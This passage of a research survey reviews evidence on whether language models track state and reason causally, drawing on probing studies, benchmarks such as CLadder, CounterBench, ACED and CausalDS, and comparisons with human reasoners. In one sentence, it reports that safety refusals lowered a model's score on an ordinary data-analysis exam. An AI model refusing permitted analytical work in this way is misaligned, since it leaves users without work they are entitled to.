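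A model could update a record of all seven boxes after every sentence, much as Othello-GPT keeps a record of the whole board. To look for such a record in CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last word of the prompt. One set predicted which box, if any, held each object. On objects that the prompt mentioned, its accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12). Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the prompt asked about, and reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set identified with high accuracy which objects the prompt had mentioned. The activations therefore contained the list of objects and the contents of one box, but no readable record of the other six.

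The team also looked for step-by-step updating elsewhere and found no evidence of it. They could not decode the contents of the affected boxes from the model's representations of the sentences that described the changes. Nor did the model work through the changes layer by layer once it reached the question. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been most readable in the earlier layers, and they weren't. The model seems to collect all the information relevant to the box in parallel when it reaches the question.

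For "put", the mechanism resembles a lookback, in which attention heads trace the box number in the question back to its earlier mentions and pass on the object's position. Largely different heads bind objects from the opening list and objects that somebody adds later, but both sets of heads pass on the positions in the same subspace.

"Remove" works differently. A sentence about removing the jar raised the model's scores for most objects in the prompt but raised the jar's score less, so the jar dropped in the ranking. This happened even when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question. Tang and colleagues suspected that the model was attaching a "removed" tag to the jar regardless of the box.

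Probes could read the tag at both the word "jar" and the box number in the sentence, and they were more accurate at the box number. But when the team deleted the tag at the box number, the model still left the jar out of its answer. When they deleted it at "jar" in an early layer, the model included the jar in its answer. The model therefore used only the tag at "jar", a word that contains no information about the box.

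### From an edit to a causal claim

Editing a model's activations shows what changes when researchers intervene. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that inferring a mechanism from that change also requires identification assumptions, the conditions under which evidence supports a causal claim. They list three for activation edits: the edited parts account for every causal pathway, the edit has not activated a dormant pathway, and the measured output reflects the property of interest.

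Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers about the internal workings of networks. None had a section on them, and five treated a success score as causal support without stating what would justify the inference. Lin and Liu chose the ten by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They also had two people judge 30 further papers, but only from details such as titles and abstracts, which nobody would expect to list every assumption. They recommend that authors state their assumptions and stress-test at least one, a recommendation that does not depend on the counts.

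In the original task, only one object of each type exists, so removing the jar from everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which the two removals would give different answers, and predicted that the models would wrongly leave the object out.

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B |
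|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The predicted failures appeared. Deleting the tag in a single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the third, it helped CodeLlama only 24% of the time, probably because the model must also determine which of the two events came later.

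This is stronger evidence than the edits alone, because the predictions concerned ordinary outputs on new prompts and could have been wrong. The case of two pills is the clearest. The first situation is less certainly a mistake, because a person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might assume the instruction was a slip and take the hat out of the right box. The larger model's 1% in the third situation also limits the account, since that model can evidently cancel a removal when the object comes back. Tang and colleagues failed to trace the rest of the removal mechanism, and think weaker box-specific signals may exist alongside the tag. All these models completed text without writing out intermediate steps, and stronger models have since appeared.

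### A standing model or an answer assembled on demand

A network could keep a standing model of a situation, updating its variables as it reads and answering every question from them. Or it could store labelled pieces of information at various points in the text and combine them only when a question arrives. Both methods can give correct answers. Othello-GPT keeps a standing model of the board, which it updates whether or not a particular square matters for the next move. The boxes results fit the second method much better. Lookbacks fall in between. The model binds each drink to a person and a container before it reaches the question, but works out what Carla believes only afterwards.

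Tracking every fact helps a language model less than it helps Othello-GPT, and attention can return to any earlier word, so the model doesn't have to store the whole situation in its latest activations. Tang and colleagues add that their prompts name every object, which may make updating less likely. By contrast, small networks that other researchers trained on rearrangement problems combined successive changes layer by layer.

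The probe results also don't rule out a record that is nonlinear or spread over several words. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports evidence of something like this in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe at the prompt's final token recovered a running count in every model. Copying that one coordinate from another prompt never changed the answer, but copying all of the final layer's activations did, even when the researchers reset the coordinate to its old value. Copying activations from a window of positions where an opening stretch of the prompt ends did transfer the state, both for counts and for a history of objects changing places.

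These models do hold some state in the middle of a prompt, in a form that a linear readout at the last word would not reveal. This state is not very robust, because with three or more swaps the models no longer tracked the overall arrangement. They could still report the latest swap and use a correct arrangement when the prompt supplied one.

Tracking entities may be easier in stories than in tasks about boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters track entities in naturalistic narratives better than people do. It also criticizes studies of the mechanism for relying on artificial tasks and making no comparison with human readers. But a high score on stories could come from either a shortcut or correct updating, because most stories contain few situations like the two pills, where the two methods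 would give different answers.

Models that write out their reasoning can make up for a weak internal record by listing what every box contains after each change. In later steps, they can read the list instead of reconstructing it. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because each tag has to last over a shorter stretch of text. Researchers can also read the list without a probe, although they would still have to check that the model's answer depends on it.

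The main difference between the two methods is whether a variable can be reused. A single variable for the contents of Box 3 would serve every question about that box, including what happens if somebody tips it over. When a network assembles each answer separately, its answers may not all describe the same situation. For example, if one pill is removed from Box 0, a model with a global tag correctly leaves it out when asked about Box 0, but also leaves out an untouched pill when asked about Box 3. Proposals to align activations with actions and outcomes therefore need to establish whether the variables exist before the question is asked.

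## Written tests of causal reasoning

Researchers can also test a model without examining its internals, by asking it a causal question in words and comparing its answer with a known one. Such tests work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect, and they cover everything a model does before it answers, including any reasoning it writes out. Their weakness is that a model can reach a correct answer in several ways. It may have read the fact in its training text, learned which answers are usually correct on a particular test, or inferred the answer from the information in the question.

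### Knowing causes and inferring them

The first results to attract wide attention came from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), in which Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. Statistical methods for this task use measurements of both variables. GPT-4 was given only the names, yet it chose the right direction about 97% of the time and beat the best statistical methods.

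This result fits the causal parrots argument well, since training text states many such facts. The task tests causal knowledge, which is useful to anyone who needs a list of plausible causes. It doesn't test causal inference, which is drawing a causal conclusion from supplied premises or data. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) points out that early tests of everyday causality mixed the two.

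Jin and colleagues built Corr2Cause to test causal inference separately from recalled facts. Each question describes a closed system of lettered variables, lists which of them correlate, and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If C caused both A and B, or if one influenced the other through C, then A and B would normally correlate too. The remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C. The models they tested scored close to chance. Fine-tuning raised the scores, but they fell again when the team renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

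Other early results were also mixed. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reported that GPT-3 and earlier models struggled to reason consistently from counterfactual premises. When the assumptions of familiar tasks were changed, models often failed to adapt, which the paper describes as a failure to learn how the state of the world affects the answer. Kıcıman and colleagues found newer models more accurate.

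### A CLadder question worked through

CLadder (Jin et al., 2023) is one of the most common written tests and covers all three levels of the causal ladder. For each question, a program chooses a causal graph, a question type and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and computes the yes-or-no answer.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reproduces a test item about a drug treatment and freckles. Among patients not assigned the treatment, 30% have freckles and 18% take all their assigned drugs. Among patients assigned the treatment, 29% have freckles and 59% take all their assigned drugs. The question is whether taking the drugs will increase the chance of freckles.

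Because of possible confounding, comparing patients who take the drugs with patients who don't could mislead. Assignment offers a way round this if it affects freckles only by changing who takes the drugs. It raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers the rate of freckles by one, so the standard estimate is

effect of taking the drugs = (0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024.

Taking the drugs makes freckles slightly less likely, so the answer is "no". Yu and Zhou report that GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA model 44% in the original tests, where guessing would score about 50%.

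### Patterns left by the question generator

A model could also reach "no" by noticing only that 29 is less than 30. Clarke and colleagues found that this comparison, combined with whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, is enough to answer nearly all of CLadder's questions about the average effect of an intervention. It fails on another item that Yu and Zhou print, in which assignment to a treatment raises the share of patients with low cholesterol from 71% to 76% and lowers the share with a sister from 48% to 8%. The shortcut would lead a model to conclude that having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol, but the correct calculation gives 0.05 / (−0.40) = −0.125, so the answer is "no".

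To test how far such shortcuts can go, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and the presence of words such as "increase". It had no representation of the causal graph, but it correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from training.

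Recent language models do better than this only if they can write out intermediate reasoning first. GPT-5.2 scored 92% with written reasoning and 76% without it. The table shows accuracy by question type for the forest and two newer models.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, no written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, written reasoning | GPT-5.5, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 87% | 84% | 94% | 95% |
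| Average effect of an intervention | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation | 90% | 66% | 93% | 94% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 73% | 70% | 95% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 72% | 93% | 94% |

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from CLadder data in their training text. Many public websites have copies of that data, and modest exposure to it would be enough to learn the patterns. Four open models initially scored 52% to 64%, but all exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94% after 16,000.

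The team also tested five frontier models on questions with information removed. Removing the background statement, the description of the causal graph, or both lowered their scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When one or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation were missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The paper's text doesn't specify whether the models could reason in writing.

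A model that guesses well after either deletion may still infer the answer from the full information when the question is intact. The probabilities a question supplies partly reveal its graph, and a statistician who saw only the four percentages in the freckles item would probably recognise the method it calls for. When the percentages are missing, someone who has to answer anyway can guess from what remains, such as the plausibility of the claim.

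Another of the team's results is harder to explain if the model was inferring its answers. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all of 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to roughly zero. On an almost identical question with different variable names, its accuracy was 8% before any deletion. Neither the wording nor the names affect the calculation. GPT-5.2 was probably answering without written reasoning, since it got 99% of questions of this type right when it reasoned in writing. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model's immediate answers are unreliable, but weaker evidence about what it can work out in several steps.

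The scores by type also fit pattern learning less well than the overall scores do. On deterministic counterfactuals, where events follow from their causes with certainty, the random forest did no better than chance, while the two reasoning models scored over 90%. The reasoning models may have learned subtler patterns than the forest could, but the simple patterns that Clarke and colleagues identified can't explain those scores.

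Collider-bias questions are the opposite case. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as a car's failure to start, which can result from a flat battery or an empty tank. Among cars that won't start, those with good batteries are more likely to have empty tanks, but the battery doesn't affect the tank. In CLadder, the answer to every such question depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". A model could therefore get them all right either by learning this pattern or by reasoning soundly about colliders. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right even with written reasoning, so it did neither consistently.

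### The disagreement over CounterBench

Patterns specific to CLadder should help little on a test from another source. *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains 1,200 counterfactual questions in which invented words such as "Ziklo" stand for events. In a simple example, with letters in place of the invented words, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and V2 causes Y, and the task is to determine whether Y would occur if X did not. The answer is "no", because without X each later event loses its only stated cause.

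Clarke and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, and all of them scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Only two of the runs allowed written reasoning, and in those GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%.

The original CounterBench paper reports a different pattern, although it also found most models near 50% with a plain prompt, including GPT-4o at 52.8%. Some gave the same answer to every question of a given type. But when the prompt told models to extract the causal graph, identify the type of question and work through the steps, GPT-4o scored 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.2%. Of the mistakes analysed under this prompt, 86% occurred while a model was working out the consequences and only 12% while it was extracting the causal relations. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model also checks its steps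 and goes back if necessary, brought several models to about 90%.

Language models can therefore do better than chance on these questions. It is unclear why two newer reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o had done with step-by-step instructions. They may have read the questions differently. In ordinary English, "X causes V1" allows for other causes of V1, in which case Y could occur without X. A prompt that tells the model to build a formal graph makes the intended reading clearer, while a model limited to a one-word answer cannot mention the ambiguity.

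The random forest also complicates the argument from CounterBench. It scored 79% on that test, so some surface patterns carry over from one test to the other. If the language models had relied on the same patterns, they should have beaten chance too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the models are evidently not using the same combination of features.

### Replacing the names

Reciting facts is a different kind of shortcut. To test for it, Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, but kept the numbers and causal structure the same. This change should not affect a model that calculates the answer.

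When words such as "smoking" and "cancer" were replaced in the stories, average accuracy on interventional questions fell 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%, across five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. The smaller models' accuracy fell most in stories about familiar causes, by 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, but rose by nearly 9 points in stories about water. Models that relied on remembered facts would show roughly this pattern, because the replacements remove well-known connections.

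Accuracy on observational questions didn't fall, and Yu and Zhou take this as evidence that placeholders don't simply make every question harder. But the five models averaged 50.8% on those questions even with the original names, so they were already guessing, and harder questions wouldn't have lowered their accuracy. The same objection applies to a second check, in which placeholders had no effect on stories that already used nonsense words. Two of the models gave nearly the same answer to every interventional question in those stories, and the other three were close to chance.

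Some of the placeholder questions are also garbled. In the printed version of the freckles item, the percentages are for X3 but the question is about X2, so nobody could answer it from the text. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that the phrasing is slightly ungrammatical but argue that this can't be the main cause, because the drop is concentrated in particular topics and question types.

The scoring also limits the conclusion, because the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer instead of letting the models reason in writing. The freckles item takes two subtractions and a division, which a person would also struggle to do instantly. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason in writing, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no valid answer.

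Clarke and colleagues' results are strong evidence that GPT-5.5 with written reasoning does not simply recite facts to answer CLadder's questions. The model scored 94.1% on stories with nonsense words and 95.2% on stories whose causal links contradict common sense, compared with 94.2% on the set labelled easy. Remembered facts would not help with nonsense words and would mislead the model on stories that contradict common sense. Written reasoning therefore seems to remove much of the dependence on names, though the model could still be using learned patterns in the numbers and wording.

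Yu and Zhou found much larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE, two tests of everyday causality, when they replaced every noun with a placeholder such as "X1". The nine larger models lost about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. But these tests depend on causal knowledge. A reader cannot tell whether a dropped object will break without knowing whether it is a glass or a cushion, and "X1" does not provide that information. The drops show that models use the meaning of nouns, as any competent reader would.

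### Inside the network when the names change

In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) asked whether replacing the names with placeholders removes information that the model needs, or whether the information is still present inside the model but doesn't affect the answer.

Yu ran Qwen2.5-7B on each question in its original form and with placeholders instead of names. Yu then copied the final token's activations, about four-fifths of the way through the layers, from the original run into the placeholder run. This raised accuracy on the placeholder version from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the original's 61.5%. The edited answer matched the original answer on 97% of questions, compared with 68.5% when the activations came from an unrelated question. By that depth, the final token's activations evidently determine the answer. But because the copied activations came from the run with the names, the result doesn't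 show that the placeholder run contained the missing information.

Yu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of original and placeholder questions, which raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 87% on the originals and from 54.5% to 89% on the placeholder versions. A probe trained to identify the story's variables from the original activations also became more accurate on the placeholder activations, improving from 48% to 69.5%. Yu concludes that the content had survived and that training taught the model to read it out for both versions.

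This is plausible but not well established. The placeholder versions keep words such as "ringing" and "coffee", so a probe could identify the story from them without any representation of its causal structure. The training set contained 1,500 CLadder questions, and Clarke and colleagues found that models trained on a similar number learn the generator's patterns. On CRASS, which was not used in training, the gap between the two versions shrank only from 34 points to about 25. Yu also reports that the original gap on larger samples of CLadder was compatible with zero, and so gives more weight to the CRASS results.

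Adding one fixed vector to the activations didn't close the gap, and neither did a more flexible conversion fitted to hundreds of questions. The difference between the two versions seems to depend on the individual question. If the model had one general variable for the causal structure and just stored it in a different place when the names changed, a fixed conversion should have worked better.

### Worlds and machines that are not in the training text

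Another way to exclude recall is to invent the causal facts. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* generates an artificial world with a known causal graph and true-or-false variables, describes examples from it in text, and fine-tunes a model on them. Training on text resembles the way models originally acquire facts, and the researchers know exactly which facts the training included.

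The models learned individual mechanisms, and they could handle changed conditions if the training had included some examples of them. But they performed poorly at combining mechanisms into new chains. For instance, if a lever opens a valve and the open valve fills a tank, such a model might learn both links but fail to predict that pulling the lever fills the tank. The researchers conclude that the models had stored local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole world.

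The failure may partly reflect the fine-tuning method, as in Park's experiment with invented cities. It also matters whether the facts are in the weights or in the prompt. GPT-5.5 could follow causal links stated in a CLadder question, which doesn't require retrieving each link from its weights.

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested reasoning about physical causation by asking four models to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. Mechanical advantage is the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight, and it depends on how the ropes and pulleys connect. The models received only the code for drawing each diagram, and their training data probably included few pulley problems in that format. The true values ranged from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, gave the exact value 26.1% of the time, against a chance level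 of 20%.

The models' estimates of mechanical advantage rose with the number of pulleys but hardly responded to rope thickness or ceiling height, which make no difference. They seemed to be counting pulleys, a rule that works roughly because systems with more pulleys often have a greater advantage. When Robertson and Wolff paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts, the models picked the working one 80.7% of the time. Robertson and Wolff then replaced the jumbles with systems that looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus picked the working system 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. The models had learned which features go with mechanical advantage, and perhaps what a working system generally looks like, but not how force travels through it. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones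 can do.

### Counterfactuals with and without hidden causes

Many written counterfactual questions don't require reasoning at the third level of the causal ladder. A full counterfactual takes three steps: infer the unobserved conditions from what actually happened, make the change, and work out the result. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and it returned 7 when the input was 3. To work out what it would have returned for an input of 5, one must first infer that the hidden number is 4, then add it to 5 to get 9. If the question states the hidden number, the first step is unnecessary and only an intervention is left.

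*Executable Counterfactuals* presents code and mathematics problems that require all three steps. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models at the time, were 25% to 40% less accurate on the counterfactual versions than on the interventional ones. Tests that leave out the first step therefore tend to overstate how well models handle counterfactuals.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no answer key. A model solves a problem, solves it again under a changed premise, then undoes the change and solves it a third time. The first and third answers should agree. For small open models, agreement didn't track accuracy closely. Most of the models were more accurate than consistent on school mathematics problems, but they were generally more consistent than accurate on short programs. Agreement alone is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because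 all three answers appear in one continuous text and a model can copy the first.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave models 220 open questions with no answer key, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another model, GPT-5.4, converted each answer into a graph of causes and effects, then judged whether the text supported each link and how well the answer covered a prepared list of mechanisms. GPT-5.5 had the highest combined score, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in low-scoring answers was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed consequence.

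Nobody knows what a world without smartphones would be like, so a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that 64.6% of the predictions were right. Half of the score measures whether an answer spells out its causal links, so a person who wrote a short, sensible reply would also lose marks. Wang and colleagues checked the automatic scores against human judges and found a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the judges. The test is a better measure of how completely models explain a chain of events than of whether they predict events correctly.

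### How people answer the same questions

Comparisons with people make it harder to argue that a system isn't reasoning at all just because it solves one version of a problem and fails another.

Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 11 tasks about colliders that psychologists had already used with people. One skill that these tasks measure is explaining away. Suppose a flat battery and an empty tank each have a 10% chance of occurring, independently, and either one stops the car. If the car won't start, the probability that the tank is empty rises to

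0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

If the driver then finds that the battery is flat, the probability falls back to 0.1, because the battery already explains the failure. People typically adjust too little. Many of the models adjusted more fully than people did, and most gave more rule-like, less graded judgements.

Replacing real-world content with abstract placeholders did not disrupt the models' reasoning in Dettki's tasks, in contrast to Yu and Zhou's result. Dettki's tasks ask for a judgement of likelihood, while Yu and Zhou's ask for a yes or no based on a calculation. Irrelevant text in the prompt did lower performance on Dettki's tasks, but step-by-step reasoning recovered much of the loss.

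People make many of the same mistakes as models when reasoning about everyday scenes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings each. People chose the correct ending 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", which 79% of people chose. With stew in place of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

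The stew answer may not be a failure of causal reasoning, because listeners usually assume that a speaker mentions the stove for a reason, and people heat stew on stoves. Either way, the errors were not random, since people who missed a question tended to miss it again on a second try. The models also did poorly on many of the versions that people missed.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the source of this similarity in the attention heads of the open model Gemma-4-12B. By making small changes to the wording, they found some heads that responded to relations, such as "north of" versus "south of", and others that responded to irrelevant details, such as a painting versus a mountain. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details quickly made the model's pattern of answers less like people's and also reduced its accuracy. Switching off the heads most sensitive to relations affected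 the similarity less than switching off random heads did.

These results support the view that Gemma-4-12B's reasoning about everyday causes is real but depends on content, much as people's does. They fit less well with the idea that it applies a single abstract causal model to every scene. However, Gemma-4-12B was right only 61% of the time, and the most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people make. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine those models' internals, so the models may have more abstract causal models or may simply match patterns better.

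## Finding causes by experiment and acting on them

CLadder and similar tests state the premises in the question, so a model never has to choose what to investigate. It can also draw on facts from its training data or patterns in the wording. A benchmark can remove these aids by inventing the causal facts and requiring the model to discover them. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated systems that have broken down.

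### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

In the main part of the benchmark, ACED-Repair, a language model acting as an agent reads a report on a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The report lists 26 measurable signals and about 25 controls. A structural causal model hidden from the agent determines the effect of changing each control. Some controls act on the real cause, while others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names, units and ranges are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal the fault.

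The agent has 32 turns and 15 experiments. In each turn it can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, run Python code on the data so far, or submit an answer.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall causes a micronutrient problem that the agent can't measure, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because a hidden factor, the planting cohort, influences all three. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. A sound investigation would change controls one at a time, notice that more irrigation raises the yield and then try several rates to find the best.

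To grade the answer, the simulator runs the recommended fix and computes

B = [U(fix) − U(no change)] / [U(best fix) − U(no change)],

where U is the expected value of the true objective. The fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In this greenhouse, the best rate raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a fix has to reach about 1,005. One that reached 950 would score 0.74 and fail. The agent must also name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlates, and give the direction of each lever's effect. Chen and colleagues count a world as accepted only if both the fix and this causal account pass.

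### Where the investigations stop

GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of the 54 test worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. Sol's three runs ranged from 22% to 43%, so the size of the gap between Sol and Astra is uncertain.

The table shows how often the fix alone worked. The figures for Opus come from a larger set of 540 worlds.

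| Causal structure | What makes it hard | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A mere correlate looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | A filter distorts the passive data | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
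| Surrogate trap | One control moves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Two independent faults each need a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second fault | 0% | 6% | 0% |

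Every model failed almost every time on the last two structures. With competing causes, agents rarely recommended fixes for both faults. In the hidden-subtype worlds, Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups three times, but each time it did not address the second fault.

Chen and colleagues could grade every experiment as if it were the agent's final answer, which shows where each investigation failed. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested the right levers in the helpful direction in almost 90% of worlds but ran a working fix in only about half. When they didn't find a working fix, they usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus tested the right levers in the helpful direction in 44% of worlds, and most open-weight models tested a true lever on its own in fewer than half. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the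 working fixes came with a correct causal account.

A working fix is only limited evidence that a solver has a causal model. A short program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose fixed 51% of the worlds, while Astra fixed 53%. The program stores nothing about how the system works except the measured effects of a few controls. It failed on competing causes and hidden subtypes, where a solver has to combine several findings.

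The random roles also make the task harder than most real investigations. An agronomist's first guesses are usually better than chance, but in these worlds they would be no better than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds where domain knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer.

Agents do much better when someone has already posed the causal question. In ACED-Query, a second part of the benchmark, agents typically have to determine whether one variable affects another, so they know what to compare. Guessing gives about 50% on such questions, and nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one agent design. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% but almost never repaired a system, so much of its difficulty with repair probably lies in choosing what to test.

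### Knowing when the data cannot answer

Analysts often can't run experiments and have to judge whether existing data can answer a causal question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives agents a story that describes the causal relations, a table of observational data and tools for writing code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the unmeasured permeability of the subsoil influences both irrigation and erosion.

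The subsidy, like the treatment assignment in CLadder's freckles question, affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The division used in the freckles question gives the average effect in the whole population only under an extra assumption, for example that irrigation affects every field equally. Without such an assumption, an agent asked for that average should decline to answer.

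All 12 agents recovered the causal graphs almost perfectly, but the stories describe those graphs, so the task tested reading comprehension more than discovery. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when the graph didn't allow it. Agents usually made this error because the story contained an instrumental variable. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

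On an exam modelled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a single right answer, including decisions to abstain. It passed 90% on a harder exam with noisier measurements. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69% on the first exam and 85% on the second, although safety refusals lowered its first score. Leban and colleagues also combine these results with the accuracy of numerical estimates into one error score. Astra had the lowest error on the first exam (0.21) but came fourth on the second (0.73), behind the open-weight GLM 5.3 (0.56), Fable 5.1 (0.63) and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.64). Astra's point estimates were better than its statements of uncertainty. Across all the models, three-quarters of the 95% intervals that missed the true value were well centred but too narrow.

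### Writing the mechanisms down

An agent can repair a system or estimate an effect without stating a complete causal model. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can state one. Each problem gives tables of the values that on-off variables took in several "worlds", including some where an experimenter forced certain variables to fixed values. The language model must write a logical formula for every variable that depends on others. A program then runs the formulas under new interventions and compares the results with the correct ones.

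Suppose a lamp and a buzzer are both on exactly when a switch is on. The formulas "buzzer = switch" and "buzzer = lamp" both fit. Forcing the lamp off while the switch is on would show which is correct, because the buzzer keeps sounding only if the first formula is right. If the problem states that the buzzer comes before the lamp in the causal order, a solver can reject the second formula without that experiment.

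GPT-5.4, the best of the nine language models, reproduced every training world and every new world in 34% of problems when it was given the order, and in 29% when it wasn't. Without the order, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 26% to 12%. When the models also weren't told which variables had no causes within the system, none exceeded 5%. A symbolic search program scored between 54% and 60% in all three conditions. It didn't score higher partly because more than one causal model can fit the worlds in a problem.

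With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 got most causal links right but usually made at least one error in the graph. Its links had an F1 score, which penalises both missing and false links, of 0.89 out of 1, and it identified the direct causes of every variable in only 28% of problems.

Language models did far better when Batzoglou gave them a causal model that fitted the data and asked them to write a different one that also fitted, and to propose an experiment to tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these cases, but found a correct model by itself in only 11% of the matching problems. Small changes to a valid model are usually enough for this task, so success shows that language models can work with a stated causal model but not that they can discover one.

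The models had to answer without running code, and developers have since released stronger ones. An agent with Python could presumably write a search program like the symbolic one, and that program would then do much of the causal discovery.

### Language models as simulators

An agent can also use a causal model to predict the result of an action before taking it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what a language model learns about the world implicitly, by predicting general text, and what it learns from explicit training on records of actions and their results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *From Word to World*. They gave models the history of an episode in a text environment and the agent's next action, and asked them to predict the environment's reply. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real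 reply exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science tasks (SciWorld) | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the environment's phrasing, because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. The scores without examples therefore understate what Claude knew about the effects of actions.

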